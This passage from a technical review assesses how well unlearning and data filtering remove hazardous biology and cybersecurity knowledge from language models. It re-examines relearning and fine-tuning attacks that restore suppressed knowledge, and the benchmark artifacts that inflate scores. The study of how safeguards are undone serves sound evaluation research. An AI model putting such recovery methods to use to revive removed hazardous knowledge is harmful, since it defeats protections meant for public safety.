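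$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on the held-out questions after fine-tuning. For the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

The rate overstates recovery somewhat, because a model that guesses scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

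The result was different for Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, the models unlearned with those two methods scored below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same fine-tuning, so there is little sign that any knowledge remained after those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, in a way that is easier to reverse. Unlearning tests that use freshly taught facts may therefore make a method look better than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

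An earlier version of this dataset accidentally listed a few names twice with different birthdays. Those duplicates were enough to reverse the conclusion, because with them the test recovered the information after unlearning.

To check that the test could detect knowledge they knew was present, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half. The layers that had learned the birthdays therefore did not change. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

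A low score after fine-tuning is weaker evidence about whether knowledge was removed than a high score is. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so that training on some facts would not help recover the rest. A low score may also mean that the attack was poorly tuned. Deeb and Roger recovered as much from a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, as from the original model, but only after a long search over learning rates and training lengths.

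### Whether biology facts are independent

Dates and random birthdays are easy to treat as separate facts, but many facts in biology follow general rules. A model that learns that one statin can cause muscle pain can guess that another statin can too. The test then counts the correct answer as stored knowledge, even though it came from new learning.

Deeb and Roger used a text-embedding model to remove questions whose wording or answers were too similar, with a stricter threshold for biology than for cybersecurity. This left 785 of 3,260 questions, and most of the discarded ones had been flagged wrongly. They also checked by hand that pairs just below the threshold did not seem to concern the same fact. But two questions can depend on the same biological mechanism without resembling each other. They used a model that had never learned the facts to check independence only for the birthdays,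 where it was least in doubt.

Practice with the test format can also raise the held-out score. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to their models' activations that produced correct answers on 32 questions, then applied the same changes during the WMDP test. This was surprisingly effective on filtered models when the questions listed four options, but not when the models had to score each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice questions. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and the WMDP scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers again suspect that the models became better at exploiting the test.

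These results suggest that even a model with nothing to recover would be expected to gain on held-out biology questions. Researchers could estimate this gain by giving a filtered model the same fine-tuning, then subtract it from the unlearned model's gain. The filtered model would not need to match the unlearned one closely. If it gained only two points, a control that learned twice as well might gain four, and the two-point difference would hardly affect a recovery of thirty points.

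Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the held-out test without such a control. They used Llama-3.1-8B and a more heavily filtered set of 144 biology questions, fine-tuning on 80% of the questions and testing on the rest. The table shows four of their biology results. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

| Unlearning method | MMLU after unlearning | Biology before fine-tuning | Biology after fine-tuning |
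|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking works like circuit breaking but acts on the outputs of the feed-forward layers. CIR strips each weight update of the directions that many texts share. MCU, which Xiao and colleagues propose, instead excludes the activations' shared directions from the unlearning objective.

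The model in the last row recovered little and kept its general ability, which looks like a success. However, the three-point difference between the last two rows means little, because a fifth of 144 questions is only about 29. Stricter filtering makes the facts more independent but the test noisier.

Something other than removal could also explain the low recovery. Xiao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning easily restores the shared directions because every example pushes the model the same way. They designed MCU to put the changes in directions specific to each example, which training on other facts cannot reliably restore. This is close to the fact-by-fact hiding that Deeb and Roger warned about. The result is evidence that an attacker who has some of the facts will not easily recover the rest, but it does not show that the rest were removed from the weights.

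Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, hold out passages instead of facts and do not fine-tune the model. They fit a linear probe to separate a model's activations on memorised passages from those on paraphrases, then test it on a memorised passage not used to fit it. To correct for differences in wording, they subtract the probe's accuracy at separating two sets of paraphrases. The remaining advantage averaged 0.323 across layers on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 0.188 in a copy with random weights, which could not have memorised anything. More than half of the average signal therefore did not require any training, although the two models showed different patterns across layers.

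### Fine-tuning on text without the target

If a model gets better at the target domain after training on unrelated text, the improvement cannot have come from target facts in that text. O'Brien and colleagues ran such a test by training models on WikiText with the same settings as their biology attack. This training undid circuit breaking but not filtering. WikiText contains some biology, and training on it might have improved test-taking, but if either had mattered much, the filtered models should have improved too.

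A clear recovery under this test is strong evidence that the model still stores the knowledge, and the test doesn't require teaching it anything hazardous. A missing recovery is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the safeguard may survive training on Wikipedia articles but fail under training closer to the target knowledge.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran a cleaner version with image classifiers, which they could retrain without the deleted pictures. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and chose 500 unusual aeroplane pictures, a tenth of that class, to delete. A network retrained without these pictures recognised just under half of them. Several unlearning methods, including a version of circuit breaking, reduced the original network's accuracy on them to about the same level.

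They then fine-tuned all the networks on only the remaining pictures. Accuracy on the deleted pictures rose to nearly 100% in many of the unlearned networks but stayed at about 50% in the retrained one. Since all the networks had the same fine-tuning, the difference must come from their starting weights. The methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights least from their original values.

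The choice of which pictures to delete was crucial. When Siddiqui and colleagues deleted typical aeroplanes or a random sample, the retrained network recognised nearly all of them before any fine-tuning, so there was no gain to measure. The same could happen with easy biology questions that a filtered model can answer from general knowledge.

Recovery also depended on the fine-tuning data, and was somewhat weaker with new pictures of the same kind than with the original training pictures. If language models behave similarly, fine-tuning on text from a model's own pretraining corpus would be a more sensitive test than fine-tuning on new text.

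Siddiqui and colleagues also added up to 100 of the deleted pictures to the fine-tuning data and tested on the others, much as Deeb and Roger did with facts. The retrained network improved slightly when all the deleted pictures showed aeroplanes, but not when they were unusual pictures from every class. Only the aeroplane pictures were therefore slightly correlated with one another. The researchers could see this only because they had a retrained network.

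Unrelated training can also repair general damage caused by unlearning. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small independent project published on LessWrong, fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions. Fine-tuning raised the RMU version's score on those questions from 28.1% to 69.5%, but its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 59.2%, so a general improvement cannot explain the recovery.

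The version treated with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had reduced this model to guessing on every subject. The mathematics problems can't have taught it biology, so some of the improvement probably came from knowledge it still had. The rest may have come from renewed skill at multiple-choice tests. A small review of the models' written answers also found many correct choices that their reasoning did not support. Researchers who use this test should therefore measure general ability before and after the fine-tuning, and preferably pose the questions without showing the model the answer options.

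### Matched histories

A model may relearn a fact quickly because it remembers the fact or because it already knows the words involved. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separates these explanations by giving copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, different training histories. The facts are invented, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". For each fact there are three histories:

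- In the learned history, the model reads the correct statement.
- In the control history, it reads about Myrorak's registry code and learns that zoridium is the element of something else. It sees both names equally often but never sees them together.
- In the wrong history, it reads that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Every fact takes each role in a different run, so no history gets easier facts than another. All the copies then train for 100 steps on about 3,000 new facts, which makes them partly forget the old ones. Zhou then teaches each copy the correct fact with the same two sentences, the same learning rate and a fresh optimizer.

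The measure is the log-odds of the correct answer among eight possible ones. Write $L_h(u)$ for its value under history $h$ after $u$ relearning updates. The savings are

$$S = \operatorname{mean}\big[(L_{\text{learned}}(u) - L_{\text{learned}}(0)) - (L_{\text{control}}(u) - L_{\text{control}}(0))\big],$$

averaged over 192 facts and over $u$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Subtracting the starting values means that a history gets no credit for beginning with a better score.

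The savings averaged 0.177 and were clearly above zero for all three training seeds. This means that in the early updates, the odds of the correct answer grew by about 19% more when the model had once learned the fact. The wrong history gave no advantage over the control (a difference of −0.002). Practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element therefore does not seem to explain the savings, although the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one and cancelled out a benefit from practice.

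The practical effect is small. Zhou taught the model a separate set of facts it had never seen, and these typically took just under four updates to reach 90% probability. Previously learned facts took about 0.69 fewer updates, or 18% less time. Zhou interpolated these times between measurements at two and four updates, and for one seed the margin of error on the difference included zero.

The test also fails if the model has not forgotten enough. Right after the histories, before any forgetting, savings were −4.89 because the learned copies could already give the answers and had almost no room to improve. At the main checkpoint, the learned copies were still somewhat ahead before relearning began. Savings remained positive after statistical adjustment for this lead, but the adjustment relies partly on extrapolation. Zhou made the copies start almost equal by overwriting the facts with wrong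 answers at a high learning rate, but this ruined the model's language ability.

Zhou studied ordinary forgetting, not unlearning, and could control the histories only because the facts were invented. Researchers could adapt the design by adding invented facts to a pretraining corpus. One model would read half of the facts and another would read the other half, with everything else the same. Researchers would apply the same unlearning method to both models, then teach both all the facts. Each model would be the never-exposed control for the facts that only the other had read, and a few thousand short sentences would hardly change benign capability. Putting the facts into pretraining would also avoid the problem that Deeb and Roger found with freshly taught birthdays. The result would show how well the method removes separate facts, but it may not carry over to a connected field such as virology.

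### A placebo subject

Real target knowledge can rarely be split into matched halves. Another option is to measure how long each model takes to learn a harmless subject that neither has seen, and use that time to correct for differences in how fast they learn.

Let $T_M(\text{target})$ and $T_M(\text{placebo})$ be the tokens to threshold of model $M$ on the two subjects. The adjusted durability ratio is

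$$D_{\text{adj}} = \frac{T_{\text{filtered}}(\text{target})\,/\,T_{\text{filtered}}(\text{placebo})}{T_{\text{unlearned}}(\text{target})\,/\,T_{\text{unlearned}}(\text{placebo})} .$$

In an invented example, a filtered model needs 200 million tokens to learn the target and 80 million to learn the placebo. An unlearned model needs 20 million for the target and 40 million for the placebo. The ordinary durability ratio is 200/20, or 10. Dividing each model's target tokens by its placebo tokens gives 2.5 for the filtered model and 0.5 for the unlearned one, so the adjusted ratio is 2.5/0.5, or 5. The filtered model needs twice as many tokens for the placebo, so slower learning in general accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 5 is possible evidence of stored knowledge.

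None of the relearning studies discussed here reports this ratio. Zhou's set of never-seen facts comes closest, since it also gives a learning time for new material, but Zhou used it to convert savings into updates rather than to correct for differences between models.

The calculation assumes that whatever slows a model on the placebo slows it by the same factor on the target. Whether this is reasonable depends on the placebo's subject. An invented language would reveal differences in general learning speed but not a lack of biology knowledge. A textbook on an invented animal, written to follow real physiology, would also show how much each model benefits from knowing biology. Ideally, learning the placebo would depend on adjacent science as much as learning the target does, and the placebo would contain none of the target material.

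The placebo also has to be equally new to both models, which is hard to guarantee with a real subject. Suppose the unlearned model in the example had been trained on some placebo text that the filter removed from the other model's corpus, and so needed only 20 million tokens to learn the placebo instead of 40 million. The adjusted ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5, understating the evidence for stored knowledge. Invented material avoids this problem, as would documents written after both models finished training, if their content is new.

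Unlearning may cause damage that the placebo doesn't detect. RMU, for example, could slow a model's learning of virology but not of an invented language. The unlearned model would then appear to store less knowledge than it does. A placebo close to biology would be more likely to reveal the damage, though the damage might not slow learning on it as much as on virology.

The adjusted ratio is usually noisier than the ordinary ratio because it depends on four measured times instead of two. If each time varied independently by about 10% between runs, the 95% margin would be a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary ratio. The adjusted ratio's margin would be narrower if runs that were slow on one subject also tended to be slow on the other. The placebo takes little extra compute, since it requires only one more fine-tuning run for each finished model.

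## Starting points, thresholds and test settings

A relearning test can give misleading numbers even when the two models have the same benign capability. Researchers also have to decide where to start counting, which score counts as recovery, how to tune the attack and what kind of question to ask, and these decisions vary widely across published studies.

### Unequal starting scores

The simplest measure of relearning is the gain, the score after fine-tuning minus the score before. It works badly when models start from different scores, as Glarou and Jaggi's 521-million-parameter models illustrate. The table gives each model's excess loss on PubMed papers over the unfiltered baseline, and the fine-tuning needed to remove it. The last column is the excess loss divided by the amount of fine-tuning.

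| Model | Excess loss at the start | Tokens to baseline loss | Average fall per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.23 | 0.12 million | 1.9 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 3.28 | 0.16 million | 21 |
| Filtering with suppression | 11.10 | 1.58 million | 7.0 |

The suppressed model learned nearly four times as fast as the filtered one on average, but it needed 13 times as many tokens to reach the threshold. Much of its fall in loss probably came from correcting extremely low probabilities, which takes little knowledge of medicine. Rathi and Radford saw a similar pattern with RMU. Their unlearned models started with a much higher loss than the filtered ones, and that loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

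Tokens to threshold is a better measure than the gain, but it still includes the tokens a model spends on this early correction. Researchers could leave them out by starting the count when each model passes the same intermediate loss $\tau_1$, and stopping it at the final threshold $\tau_2$:

$$T(\tau_2) - T(\tau_1).$$

This suits a claim about stored knowledge, but for a claim about durability, measurement should start at the beginning of relearning, because an attacker has to do the early part too.

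Starting scores differed when Xiao and colleagues compared unlearning methods. On cybersecurity questions, MLP Breaking with CIR lowered accuracy to 20.2%, and fine-tuning on other facts raised it to 37.2%, a gain of 17.0 points. With MCU added, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 31.6%, a gain of 5.7 points. Half of the apparent 11.3-point reduction in the gain comes from the higher starting score with MCU.

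The lower starting score is also below the 25% that guessing would give. Xiao and colleagues measure accuracy as the average probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, so this model was slightly biased against correct answers. Losing that bias alone could have raised its score back to 25%.

To make a fairer comparison, they saved a copy of the model after every epoch of unlearning and set the same limit on WikiText loss for both methods. They attacked every copy, then compared copies that had nearly equal accuracy before the attack. The table gives WikiText loss relative to the original model.

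| Questions | Method | Unlearning steps | WikiText loss | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking with CIR | 96 | 1.0001 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | The same with MCU | 208 | 0.9991 | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking with CIR | 154 | 1.0007 | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | The same with MCU | 231 | 1.0005 | 22.8% | 25.4% |

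MCU still has an advantage after matching. On cybersecurity, its advantage in the gain shrinks from 11.3 points to 6.6, while its advantage in final accuracy hardly changes, going from 5.6 points to 6.3. On biology, matching makes little difference to either.

The cybersecurity test set, with about 41 questions, is nearly as small as the biology one. The models with MCU were also trained for more unlearning steps, more than twice as many for cybersecurity. They may resist relearning because of where MCU puts its changes, as Xiao and colleagues argue, or partly because of the extra steps. Another test in the paper favours the first explanation. When Xiao and colleagues excluded random directions from the unlearning objective instead of the shared ones, accuracy after the attack was 37.6%, against 31.6% with MCU.

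The same procedure could help compare unlearning with filtering. A researcher could save checkpoints during unlearning and attack the one whose target score equals the filtered model's. This would take little effort, but the chosen checkpoint might be a weaker safeguard than the finished unlearned model.

### Baseline loss as a threshold

Many studies use the unfiltered baseline's loss as the threshold, but this doesn't give them a common standard. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, with 1.03 billion parameters, reached that threshold after 0.10 million tokens, while Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered Wikipedia model needed 85 million. Model size doesn't explain the difference, which is about as large between models of similar size.

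| | Glarou and Jaggi | Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 224 million | 254 million |
| Pretraining text | Educational web pages | Wikipedia |
| Fine-tuning text | PubMed papers | Wikipedia, half of it biology |
| Target-domain tokens per step | 41,000 | About 260,000 |
| Filtered model, tokens to baseline loss | 0.12 million | 85 million |
| RMU model, tokens to baseline loss | 0.17 million | About 13 million |

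Nobody has tested the reasons for the difference, so what follows is inference. The most likely reason is the kind of text. Glarou and Jaggi's baseline had trained on web pages and probably had little practice with research papers, so its PubMed loss was easy to approach. A filtered model could do so by learning the style of the papers, an advantage the baseline never had. The starting gap was also small, at 0.21 for the largest model. On Wikipedia, the filtered models already knew the style and the baseline had trained on the biology articles, so most of the gap there must have come from knowledge of biology.

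Results on medical questions support this explanation. Glarou and Jaggi retested their models when each first matched the baseline's PubMed loss, and the filtered models had become no better at medical questions. Their excess loss on the correct answers rose from 1.36 to 1.39 in the smallest model, from 1.26 to 1.32 in the next and from 1.37 to 1.54 in the model with 521 million parameters. But in that last model, loss also rose by 0.24 on biology questions and by 0.09 on general ones. Training on papers had apparently made it slightly worse at answering questions in general, which could have hidden a small gain in medicine.

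Leftover medical text may also have helped. In a test, Glarou and Jaggi's filter caught 99% of medical documents, and 45% of what it removed was medical. If these rates held for the whole corpus, and documents were of average length, the 224-million-parameter model would have trained on roughly 5 million tokens of missed medical documents, about 40 times as much as the attack used. Shilov and colleagues' filter must have missed some biology too, so leftover text can explain only part of the difference.

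Finally, the size of each training step matters when recovery takes only a few steps. A single step in the Wikipedia experiment used more target text than Glarou and Jaggi's entire attack on a filtered model. Results for the RMU models also differ by a factor of about 75 between the studies. Test conditions therefore probably account for a large part of the gap between the filtered models. The RMU comparison is rough because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered.

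Their best-known result is that suppression withstands 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering does, about 51 steps compared with two or three. They acknowledge that these budgets are small in absolute terms, since even the larger is 0.010% of the suppressed model's pretraining. The difference is real under their attack, but a count of two or three steps is sensitive to details such as the optimizer. The smallest filtered model needed 0.13 million tokens when they used Muon for both pretraining and the attack, and 0.27 million when they used AdamW for both.

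A moving threshold would remove much of the effect of style. Researchers would fine-tune the unfiltered baseline on the same papers and record when the filtered model's loss comes within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the baseline's after the same number of tokens:

$$L_{\text{filtered}}(t) - L_{\text{baseline}}(t) \le \varepsilon .$$

Both models would then have had the same practice with research papers, so more of the remaining gap would reflect medicine and related science.

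### Loss on papers and loss on questions

At 1.03 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model needed nine times as many tokens as the token-filtered model to reach the baseline's PubMed loss. When they continued the attack to about 16 million tokens, or 0.08% of pretraining, the two models ended with about the same loss on medical questions. The 521-million-parameter models also converged, but later in the attack.

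Suppression delays improvement on medical questions as well as on PubMed text. When the 521-million-parameter models first matched the baseline's PubMed loss, their excess loss on medical questions was nearly the same, at 2.34 for token filtering and 2.32 for suppression. The token-filtered model had used 0.18 million tokens and the suppressed model 1.58 million, so the attacker needed about nine times as many tokens against suppression to reach that level on either PubMed text or medical questions. With 8 million tokens, the attacker would have found no difference between the two models on medical questions, so a single threshold can show only one of these results.

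The document-filtered and token-filtered models had the same loss on PubMed papers but differed in medical knowledge. On medical questions, the document-filtered model had an excess of 1.54, compared with 2.34 for the token-filtered model. An auditor using PubMed loss alone would have called both models fully recovered.

Rathi and Radford point out another problem with loss on target text. A token-filtered model that still receives medical words as input is never trained to predict them, so its loss on them will be high even if it has learned something about their meaning from that input. They therefore also tested their largest models on multiple-choice questions and on written answers to health questions.

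### Learning rates

The speed of relearning depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too low slows learning, and one that is too high may make training unstable. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ for all their fine-tuning attacks. Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi, and Lee and colleagues instead tuned the rate for each model.

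Suppose a fixed rate makes the filtered model take $k_f$ times as many tokens as it would at its own best rate, and the unlearned model $k_u$ times as many. Write $D$ for the durability ratio at the fixed rate and $D^*$ for the ratio when each model has its best rate. Then

$$\frac{D}{D^*} = \frac{k_f}{k_u}.$$

If the fixed rate triples the attack time for the filtered model but adds only 20% for the unlearned one, it inflates the durability ratio by a factor of 2.5. To produce a tenfold ratio between equally durable models, it would have to slow the attack on the filtered model ten times as much as the attack on the unlearned one.

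A low learning rate could plausibly favour filtering over unlearning, because small weight changes may be enough to undo unlearning, while a filtered model has to learn a lot of new material. O'Brien and colleagues used a fifteenth of their peak pretraining rate, which may have been too low for their filtered models.

However, the best learning rates that Glarou and Jaggi found don't support this argument. Their filtered models learned fastest at the same rate as the RMU models or at half that rate. For instance, in models with 224 million parameters pretrained with AdamW, the best rate was $5\times10^{-4}$ after filtering and $10^{-3}$ after RMU. An attack at the filtered model's best rate would have been too slow for the RMU model and made unlearning look more durable. But their attacks ended after a few steps, and the best rate for a quick change of style may not be the best for learning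 virology over 10,000 steps. The direction of any bias in O'Brien and colleagues' result is therefore unknown, and only attacks at several learning rates could determine it.

O'Brien and colleagues also averaged the results of attacks that changed all the weights with those of attacks that trained only a small set of added weights. An attacker would use whichever worked better. Training the small set may be enough to reverse a safeguard but not to add much new knowledge. If so, the average would make filtering look more durable than it is against the better attack.

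Researchers can't always tell in advance which attack is stronger. Xiao and colleagues describe training an unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations as a strictly stronger threat than ordinary fine-tuning. On a model unlearned with gradient ascent, this attack raised cybersecurity accuracy to 58.6%, compared with 57.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a model unlearned with MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, it reached 28.7%, compared with 31.6%. These differences are small for 41 questions, but they are no evidence that the new attack was stronger against the more robust model.

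### Questions that give away their answers

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and a capable model can score higher by finding subtler clues in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues gave three large language models the options without the questions. The models chose correctly 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff before the benchmark's release, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

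Removing the questions that these models could guess left 868, which O'Brien and colleagues call the robust subset. The table gives their own models' accuracy on the removed questions and on the robust subset. The scores on the robust subset differ slightly from those quoted earlier for the same models, presumably because they come from a separate evaluation.

| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Robust subset |
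|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist throughout | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Blocklist, then science replaced | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering with the blocklist throughout lowered accuracy by 24 points on the guessable questions and by 8.5 points on the robust subset. Clues in the options evidently help a model more when it knows some biology, perhaps because it can rule out options that make no sense. Compared with the other filter, the blocklist throughout looks better on all questions but slightly worse on the robust subset, although neither difference is large enough to be reliable.

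The robust subset still lists four options, so a model may find clues that the three guessing models missed. The version without visible options, known as the cloze version, gives away less. For each answer $a$ to a question $q$, the evaluator computes how well the model predicts the text of the answer, corrected for its length. If length is measured in tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

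and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions. It leaves out those that make sense only with the options in view, such as questions with "All of the above" as an answer.

The test format affected which safeguard looked better even before any fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but that filtering did slightly better on the cloze version, where their filtered models scored no better than chance. The cloze version is harder to exploit, but it isn't a pure test of knowledge either, because a model that has learned how virology papers are phrased may give a higher score to whichever answer sounds most like one.

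Glarou and Jaggi also leave out the options, but they measure only the loss on the correct answer. That loss can fall simply because the model has learned how medical answers are usually worded. The cloze version compares the correct answer with wrong ones, which cancels some of this improvement.

Models can also differ in how much they have practised the test format, which researchers call training on the test task. O'Brien and colleagues examine the effect of such practice on filtered models in an appendix. To make their models familiar with the task, they also included instruction data in the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, including 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions. A model that has had this practice gains less from learning the format during an attack. If only one of two models has had it, their scores may rise at different speeds for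 reasons unrelated to biology.

### False documents that raised scores

The false biology documents that raised WMDP scores came from an attempt to strengthen filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that a model might resist relearning better if it had learned false information about the target domain. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the WMDP forget set in two versions, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one that changed the text radically and kept bringing in high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the last phase of pretraining.

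The models trained on the false documents may have learned slightly more slowly during attacks, but O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the documents improved on filtering alone. They suspect that the documents helped the models exploit the test, and they think that rewriting each document separately failed to give the models a coherent set of false beliefs.

Another possible explanation for the higher scores is that the models learned some real facts, so the scores partly reflect knowledge. A rewritten paper may keep many true statements alongside the false ones, especially in the version with subtle errors. Someone would have to check the documents claim by claim to find out.

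If O'Brien and colleagues are right, false documents could serve as a control for relearning attacks. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a filtered model on real papers and another on false versions of the same papers. They would use the second copy's gain in score to estimate how much of the first copy's gain comes from vocabulary, style and test-taking, and would attribute the rest to the facts in the papers. Any true statements left in the false versions would lead them to underestimate the contribution of those facts.

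### What to report

A published comparison should state each model's target score before fine-tuning and show the whole curve for every model, including the unfiltered baseline. Readers can then see whether an early drop reflects a quick correction or steady learning, and apply their own thresholds. The comparison should report results for at least one loose threshold and one strict threshold that every model needs dozens of steps to reach. It should also report a second measure, such as cloze questions alongside loss on papers.

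Studies should report fine-tuning budgets both in tokens and as a share of pretraining, because the two measures can rank attacks differently. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million tokens, 3.6 times the 85 million that Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered model needed. But those 305 million tokens were only 0.055% of pretraining, while 85 million tokens is 2.3% of the Wikipedia corpus. Studies should also report the number of tokens per step, since it limits how precisely they can measure a fast recovery.

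A paper should list the learning rates tried and the best one for each model, and give results for individual attacks as well as the average. To help readers judge random variation, it should also report how many times the fine-tuning was repeated and how many times the pretraining or unlearning was. If a model reaches the threshold in three steps, a one-step difference between repeats changes its step count by a third.

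## Published comparisons of filtering and unlearning, re-examined

A developer can filter the training data, apply unlearning to the trained model, do both, or do neither, which gives four kinds of model. The main published studies compare different pairs of these, and that difference explains at least one apparent contradiction between their results. Let $T_F$ be the tokens to threshold for a filtered model, $T_U$ for a model trained on the full corpus and then unlearned, and $T_{FU}$ for a model that was both filtered and unlearned. The unfiltered baseline needs no tokens when the threshold is its own score. O'Brien and colleagues attacked all four kinds of model. Rathi and Radford compare $T_F$ with $T_U$, and Shilov and colleagues made the same comparison with Wikipedia. Glarou and Jaggi compare $T_F$ with $T_{FU}$.

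### Circuit breaking with and without filtering

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking by training small sets of added weights at several layers of the model. They also tested a version with latent adversarial training, in which an optimiser disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge while the model is trained to suppress it. The table shows the results of attacking the models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers. The starting scores are for the harder multiple-choice questions.

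| Training data | Without circuit breaking | With circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | Starts at 43.0%, so has nothing to recover | Starts at 29.5%, but resists the attack less well than the filtered models |
| Filtered corpus | Starts at 34% to 35% and resists the attack for 10,000 steps | Resists about as well as with filtering alone, perhaps slightly better |

On the multiple-choice test, circuit breaking gave the lower score before the attack, but filtering held up better during it, so the two curves must cross. Combining the safeguards clearly helped against attacks that don't train the model on new text, such as putting 16 solved questions in the prompt or perturbing the activations. The researchers say only that the combination might help slightly against fine-tuning.

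The fourth model makes it possible to check whether circuit breaking itself makes learning easier or does enough damage to slow it a lot. The filtered model with circuit breaking relearned no faster than the one without, and at most slightly more slowly. Circuit breaking therefore seems to have little effect on how fast a model learns new biology, although its side effects could differ in a model that has more target knowledge to suppress.

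Comparing $T_{FU}$ with $T_U$ holds circuit breaking constant. Only the filtered model withstood the attack, so the difference must come from the training data. But the filter removed harmless biology along with the hazard-related text from the training data of both filtered models. To separate the effects of the two removals, researchers would need a fifth model, trained without the hazard-related text but with the harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues took a small step towards this by replacing one model's missing science late in training, and that model also resisted the attack.

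Another result suggests that removing text from the pretraining data does not by itself make a model hard to fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another group had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. This is weak evidence about biology, because the filter targeted tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests, which a model can pick up without learning many facts.

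### The order-of-magnitude claim

O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering outperforms existing safeguards applied after training by more than an order of magnitude. They base this partly on their own circuit-broken models and partly on attacks that other researchers ran on other models. They report that those attacks undid the safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. If "several hundred" means 300 to 900, then 10,000 steps is about 11 to 33 times as many.

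Steps are a poor unit for this comparison because each step in the 10,000-step attack covers up to about 33,000 tokens. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts hidden in their models by training on only 628 short questions. If the other attacks were similarly small, counting tokens would raise the ratio. But some of the earlier safeguards only trained a model to refuse, and a few examples may reverse a refusal when the model already has the facts, whereas a filtered model has to learn them from the attack text. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning attacks are difficult to compare across studies.

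The comparison with their own circuit-broken models is cleaner, because those models have the same architecture and number of pretraining tokens and underwent the same attack. However, the main text shows curves without choosing a threshold or stating when each model reached it. For the durability ratio to be at least 10 at a given score, the circuit-broken model has to reach that score within 1,000 steps and the filtered model has to stay below it for all 10,000, in which case the ratio would be a lower bound. Readers can look for such a score on the curves, but the ratio will depend on the score they choose.

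Missing biology knowledge could fully explain a tenfold ratio only if it slowed relearning tenfold. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, relearning took about 8% longer in a model that had lost much of its medicine, chemistry and earth science. The effect could be much larger in a 6.9-billion-parameter model learning virology, but even a doubling of the relearning time would leave a fivefold difference. The use of a single learning rate is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because nobody knows which safeguard it favoured.

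A later experiment is consistent with the claim that filtered models relearn slowly. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned the most strictly filtered of these models on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the WMDP forget set. They report that the fine-tuned model did not exceed the capabilities of the unfiltered models. Their attack was milder than the original. It used about a third as much target text and half the learning rate, and it trained only added weights. The experiment also included no unlearned model, so it doesn't test the ratio.

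Quirke and colleagues ran the experiment to find out which training tokens had raised the model's score. When they removed the 10% of tokens that their method rated most influential and repeated the fine-tuning, the loss on the test questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The filtered model's gain therefore depended heavily on particular passages, as we would expect if it were learning the material afresh. Some of those passages may have taught the model to exploit the test, so the result doesn't show how much it learned about biology. It would be useful to repeat the experiment on an unlearned model, because if fine-tuning mainly reverses a suppression, it should matter less which passages the model reads.

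### Three filters and one unlearned model

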